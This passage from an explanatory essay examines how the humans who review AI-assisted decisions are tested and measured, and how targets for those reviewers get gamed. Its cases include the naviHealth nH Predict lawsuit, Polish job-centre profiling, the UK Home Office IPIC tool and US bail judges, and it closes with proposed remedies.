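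In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians chose the wrong treatment for the affected conditions 38% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing faulty predictions. If the faulty predictions never accidentally prevented a mistake, they account for 12 of every 50 wrong choices, or 24%. So for any one patient who got the wrong treatment, the clinician would more likely than not have made the same mistake unaided. A patient who had to prove that the AI caused the mistake would probably lose, even though the group results show harm.

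For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable method. An expert could look at what the overseers had learned about automation bias and how long they spent on each decision. If a reviewer approved a 20-page file in nine seconds, the time stamp is good evidence of inattention. A ten-minute review proves much less, because the reviewer may have read the file carefully and still deferred to the AI. These obstacles strengthen the case for testing in advance, when an office can still collect results from many decisions.

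### What if accuracy isn't the point?

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it didn't make decisions more accurate, and Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. An AI system has no legal personality, so a human overseer gives the victim of a bad decision someone to hold accountable. A person can also respond to circumstances that a fixed standard leaves out. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student has a learning disability or is looking after siblings at home, and allows more time for the work.

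This is a good reason not to abolish human review just because it fails an accuracy test. It applies best to appeals, where the applicant wants someone to listen and explain. It is a weaker reason not to test reviewers at all, since a reviewer who never opens the file can't show empathy either. Article 14 also gives oversight a different purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

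The argument from accountability could also lead to unfair blame. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats when the real causes are bad procedures, poor interfaces or too many alerts. Holding someone responsible for an error is fair only if they had a reasonable chance of catching it, and a test can help show whether they did.

### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS's 2025 paper offers practical advice and expressly avoids interpreting the law. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants deployers to treat the system as if it were deciding on its own. Its other proposals include:

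- regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, and of whether they should record their own judgement before seeing its output;
- a second reviewer for critical decisions, either checking the first one's verdict or judging independently at the same time;
- simulated anomalies and short questions during the working day, to keep reviewers alert and measure their attention;
- reviewing a sample of decisions where checking all of them is impractical, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases;
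- ways for the people affected to appeal and report errors.

The simulated anomalies are planted errors, and the paper cites the airport system as a model. It also acknowledges that sampling usually finds a harmful decision only after it has taken effect and may miss errors that affect a small group. External audits make sense because managers may not want to hear that their reviewers fail, and because staff may put the company's interests first, as they did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

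The paper also presents an earlier proposal by Laux, which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. The proposal would require organisations to write a detailed report justifying their use of an automated system and to publish the results of empirical tests of their overseers. The EDPS itself sees an "urgent need" for standard metrics of oversight performance, but it doesn't define them or suggest a minimum score.

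## What goes wrong when these measures become targets?

Once an organisation measures how well its reviewers do, it may be tempted to set a target, with a bonus for those who meet it or a warning for those who don't. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law. The more people use a number to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The popular version of Goodhart's claim, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

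One of Campbell's examples closely resembles testing overseers with planted errors. Schools in Texarkana paid contractors to teach struggling pupils and based the pay on how much the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

A measure tracks quality only while people have no reason to manipulate it. Suppose the careful reviewers in an office override 7% of the AI system's decisions and the careless ones override 1%. While nobody pays attention to the override rate, it is a fair guide to who reads the files. Then a manager sets a minimum of 7%. The careful reviewers carry on as before, and the careless ones reverse another 6% of decisions, more or less at random. The override rate no longer shows who reads the files, which is an example of Goodhart's law, and the office makes more wrong decisions than before, which is an example of Campbell's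 law.

A bonus can also reward luck instead of skill, even when nobody cheats. Suppose 40 reviewers each have a 70% chance of catching any given error, and the office gives each of them 20 planted errors. There is about a 76% chance that at least one of them will catch 18 or more and appear better than the others despite being equally skilled.

### The cheapest way to meet each target

| Target | Cheapest way to meet it | Effect on decisions |
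|---|---|---|
| High agreement between reviewers | Copy the AI system, or drop hard cases from the rubric | Shared mistakes go unnoticed |
| Minimum override rate | Reverse decisions at random | New errors |
| Maximum override rate | Approve everything | All the AI's errors stand |
| High score on planted errors | Learn what planted files look like | Real errors get no extra attention |
| High intervention success rate | Intervene only when an error is blatant | Most errors stand |
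| Minimum number of bias flags | Flag trivia | Serious flags get lost among the rest |
| Few deadlocks | Get dissenters to give way | Depends on who gives way |
| Minimum review time | Leave the file open | Slower decisions, no better |

The override quota does the most obvious damage. A reviewer who reverses 70 of the 1,000 decisions at random has an override rate of 7%, almost the same as Reviewer A's 7.3%. On average, 3.5 of those reversals correct an error and 66.5 create one. That leaves 113 errors, compared with 53 after Reviewer A and 50 with no review.

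An office can raise its agreement figures without any reviewer behaving badly. Reviewers C and D disagreed on 60 of 1,000 decisions, and their kappa was 0.37. Suppose the office rewrites its rubric so that 40 of those cases no longer count, half flagged only by C and half only by D. Kappa rises to 0.66, although neither reviewer judges any better. The people who rewrote the rubric may honestly believe they made it clearer. Reviewers who copy the AI system score even higher, because their final verdicts always match.

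Planted errors are a valid test only as long as reviewers can't recognise them. Suppose a reviewer who catches 70% of all errors learns to recognise three quarters of the planted files from their template. The reviewer's score on planted errors rises to 92.5%, while the detection rate for real errors stays at 70%. That rate may fall if the reviewer relaxes whenever a file looks genuine.

The effect of a target for reducing deadlocks depends on who gives way when reviewers disagree. Three reviewers like Reviewer A who must agree unanimously would deadlock on 141 of 1,000 cases. If whoever is outnumbered always gives way, deadlocks fall to zero and the panel makes about 15 errors, as it would under majority rule. If the two junior reviewers always give way to their senior colleague, deadlocks also fall to zero, but the panel makes 53 errors, as a single reviewer would.

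People can meet two other targets by doing very little. A reviewer who corrects three glaring errors and lets the other 47 through has an intervention success rate of 100%. Reviewer J already meets a target of 50 bias flags, although only five of those flags are justified.

A minimum review time also makes careless reviews harder to detect. A nine-second approval is evidence of carelessness, but once the office requires five minutes, a careless reviewer opens the file, waits and then approves it, and the log no longer shows anything wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, and meeting every target would make that illusion more convincing.

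### naviHealth and UnitedHealth

The best-known real case involves a target for following an algorithm's predictions. naviHealth, which became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020, manages rehabilitation stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with about six million other patients.

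In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. According to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of STAT's series, employees were under pressure to stick almost exactly to the projections or lose their jobs. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the company averaged over many patients, an employee could give one patient five extra days only by taking five days from others. Such a target penalises justified and unjustified overrides equally.

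UnitedHealth Group disputes that the tool decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that only physicians deny care, case by case and without relying on nH Predict. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a stay or refer it to one of about 122 physicians, but can't deny it. The company does say that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates when they review a patient's case. Even if the company's account is accurate, a target for coordinators could affect patients by changing how many cases reach a physician and when.

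The memorandum comes from a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records could show whether the target existed as STAT described it and what happened to staff who missed it. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage.

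That question is still open. On 1 September 2026 the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead as a class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

The same article, which is critical of insurers, traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the lawsuit, where the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other denials.

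HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) provides better data on appeals. The US health department's inspector general looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all the denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99%, depending on how many of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong.

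Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. naviHealth also denied 14% of requests, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. These figures are worrying, but they can't be used to test the effect of the 1% target, because they concern admission rather than length of stay, and UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisations in May 2023.

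The March 2026 order also cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the order, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealthcare introduced both at the same time, and the 1% target was for 2023, so the increase can't show what effect the target had.

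### Pressure without a numerical target

Staff may follow an AI system for reasons other than a quota. At Poland's job centres, where some managers discouraged overrides, clerks rarely changed the algorithm's categories. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the rules also made the categories hard to change. About a third of unemployed people were in the lowest category, which reduced their chances of getting help.

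In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. A ministry that judged the tool by its override rate might still have concluded that the clerks trusted it. The evaluation's figures count offices rather than clerks, so they don't show how many clerks followed advice they thought was bad. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, also find that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, so the system lacked one of the usual ways of discovering wrong decisions.

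In Britain, the dispute is about how much work it takes to reject a recommendation from IPIC, the Home Office's tool for identifying and prioritising immigration cases for officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

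Suppose an official gets 100 recommendations a day and doubts 20 of them. If explaining each rejection takes three minutes, rejecting all 20 adds an hour of work. In the annotation experiment, requiring extra effort to make corrections led people to correct fewer wrong suggestions, so the official could plausibly become biased towards accepting recommendations.

The Home Office says that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting the tool's recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also says that accepting a recommendation triggers no action until someone enters it in the main casework system. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports these statements and accepts the department's description of the tool. But the ICO was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and it didn't test how well officials check the recommendations.

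The department also told the regulator that it checks a random sample of data from a feature or business rule every year. As described, this check tests the tool's data and rules rather than the officials' decisions.

The evidence shows an incentive but not its effect, because neither side's account gives the rejection rate or says how many recommendations deserved rejection. In *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International reports that it complained to the regulator about IPIC and another tool on 18 August 2025. Representatives of affected migrants say, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

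The clearest evidence that outside pressure changes how people use an algorithm comes from US bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

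A likely explanation is that voters hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but not about one who was jailed and would have committed no crime if released. Following the algorithm's advice to detain protects a judge from the mistake that voters can see. These judges would have seemed to improve before each election if an office had scored them by how often they followed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least of this kind, won't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

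### What might make targets harder to game?

One remedy is to pair measures so that gaming one worsens the other, such as a minimum detection rate and a maximum false intervention rate. The reviewer who reverses decisions at random scores 7% on both, which would fail any sensible minimum for detection. Someone who objects to everything would fail on false interventions. In the baggage experiment, stricter instructions raised both detections and false alarms, so a pair of measures can expose people who have only become quicker to object. The experiment didn't test whether pairing measures makes people review better.

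Pairing two measures doesn't help if both come from test files that reviewers can recognise. A reviewer who knows which files are planted can catch all the planted errors without flagging any of the planted correct decisions. The people who prepare the files should therefore work apart from the reviewers, vary the templates and retire a case once its reviewer has learned that it was a test. The best warning sign is a growing gap between scores on planted errors and detection rates in audits of ordinary work.

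Requiring reasons for approvals as well as overrides would remove the imbalance that Privacy International describes. The experiment on effort gives this idea some support, but it made corrections harder, not approvals, so this remedy could have a different effect. Reviewer A approves 927 of 1,000 decisions, and at one minute each, the explanations would take more than 15 hours. Reviewers who have to write that many will soon paste the same phrase, such as "meets the criteria", into all of them. It would take less time to require reasons for a random tenth of approvals, and to tell the reviewer which ones only after the verdict is final.

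Auditing a random sample of finished decisions against outcomes is the hardest check to game, because any decision might be in the sample. The sample has to include approvals and cases that nobody appealed. At the 19 US insurers, for example, experts could examine a few hundred of the unappealed denials, which would greatly narrow the range of 17% to 99%.

Audits of individual reviewers need larger samples. About 1.6% of the decisions that Reviewer A approves are wrong, compared with 5% for someone who approves everything. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, an office would need to audit roughly 440 approvals from each. Most offices would have the resources to do this only for whole teams. The auditors also need some independence, since a manager whose bonus depends on the result has the same reason to manipulate it as the reviewers do.

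The remaining option is to keep measurement separate from pay. An office could show individual scores only to reviewers and their trainers, and show managers only the team's results. Managers could still cut caseloads or fix a confusing screen. The evidence for this approach is indirect. The bail judges changed their behaviour when their jobs were at stake and changed it back afterwards, which suggests that lower stakes reduce distortion, but doesn't show that reviewers with nothing at stake do a good job.

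### The case for targets

Poor review may continue if measuring it has no consequences. The weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly didn't catch up on their own. Measuring a team that catches 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, protects nobody if its manager changes nothing in response.

Most offices already have a target for the number of files each person closes. Careful reviewers are slower, just as the baggage screeners were slower under stricter instructions. If an office drops its quality targets because it fears people will game them, but keeps counting closed files, it rewards people for closing files without reading them.

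A minimum score is probably safer than a bonus for the highest score, because a reviewer who is comfortably above the minimum gains nothing by cheating. Many European airports set a minimum score for their X-ray screeners.

Penalties should also be milder when the test is less precise. Suppose reviewers must catch at least 11 of 20 planted errors, and each of the 40 reviewers in an office has a 70% chance of catching any given error. About two of them will fail each round by chance. If the penalty is a day of training, the office loses two days of work, but if it is dismissal, the office fires two people who are as good as the rest.
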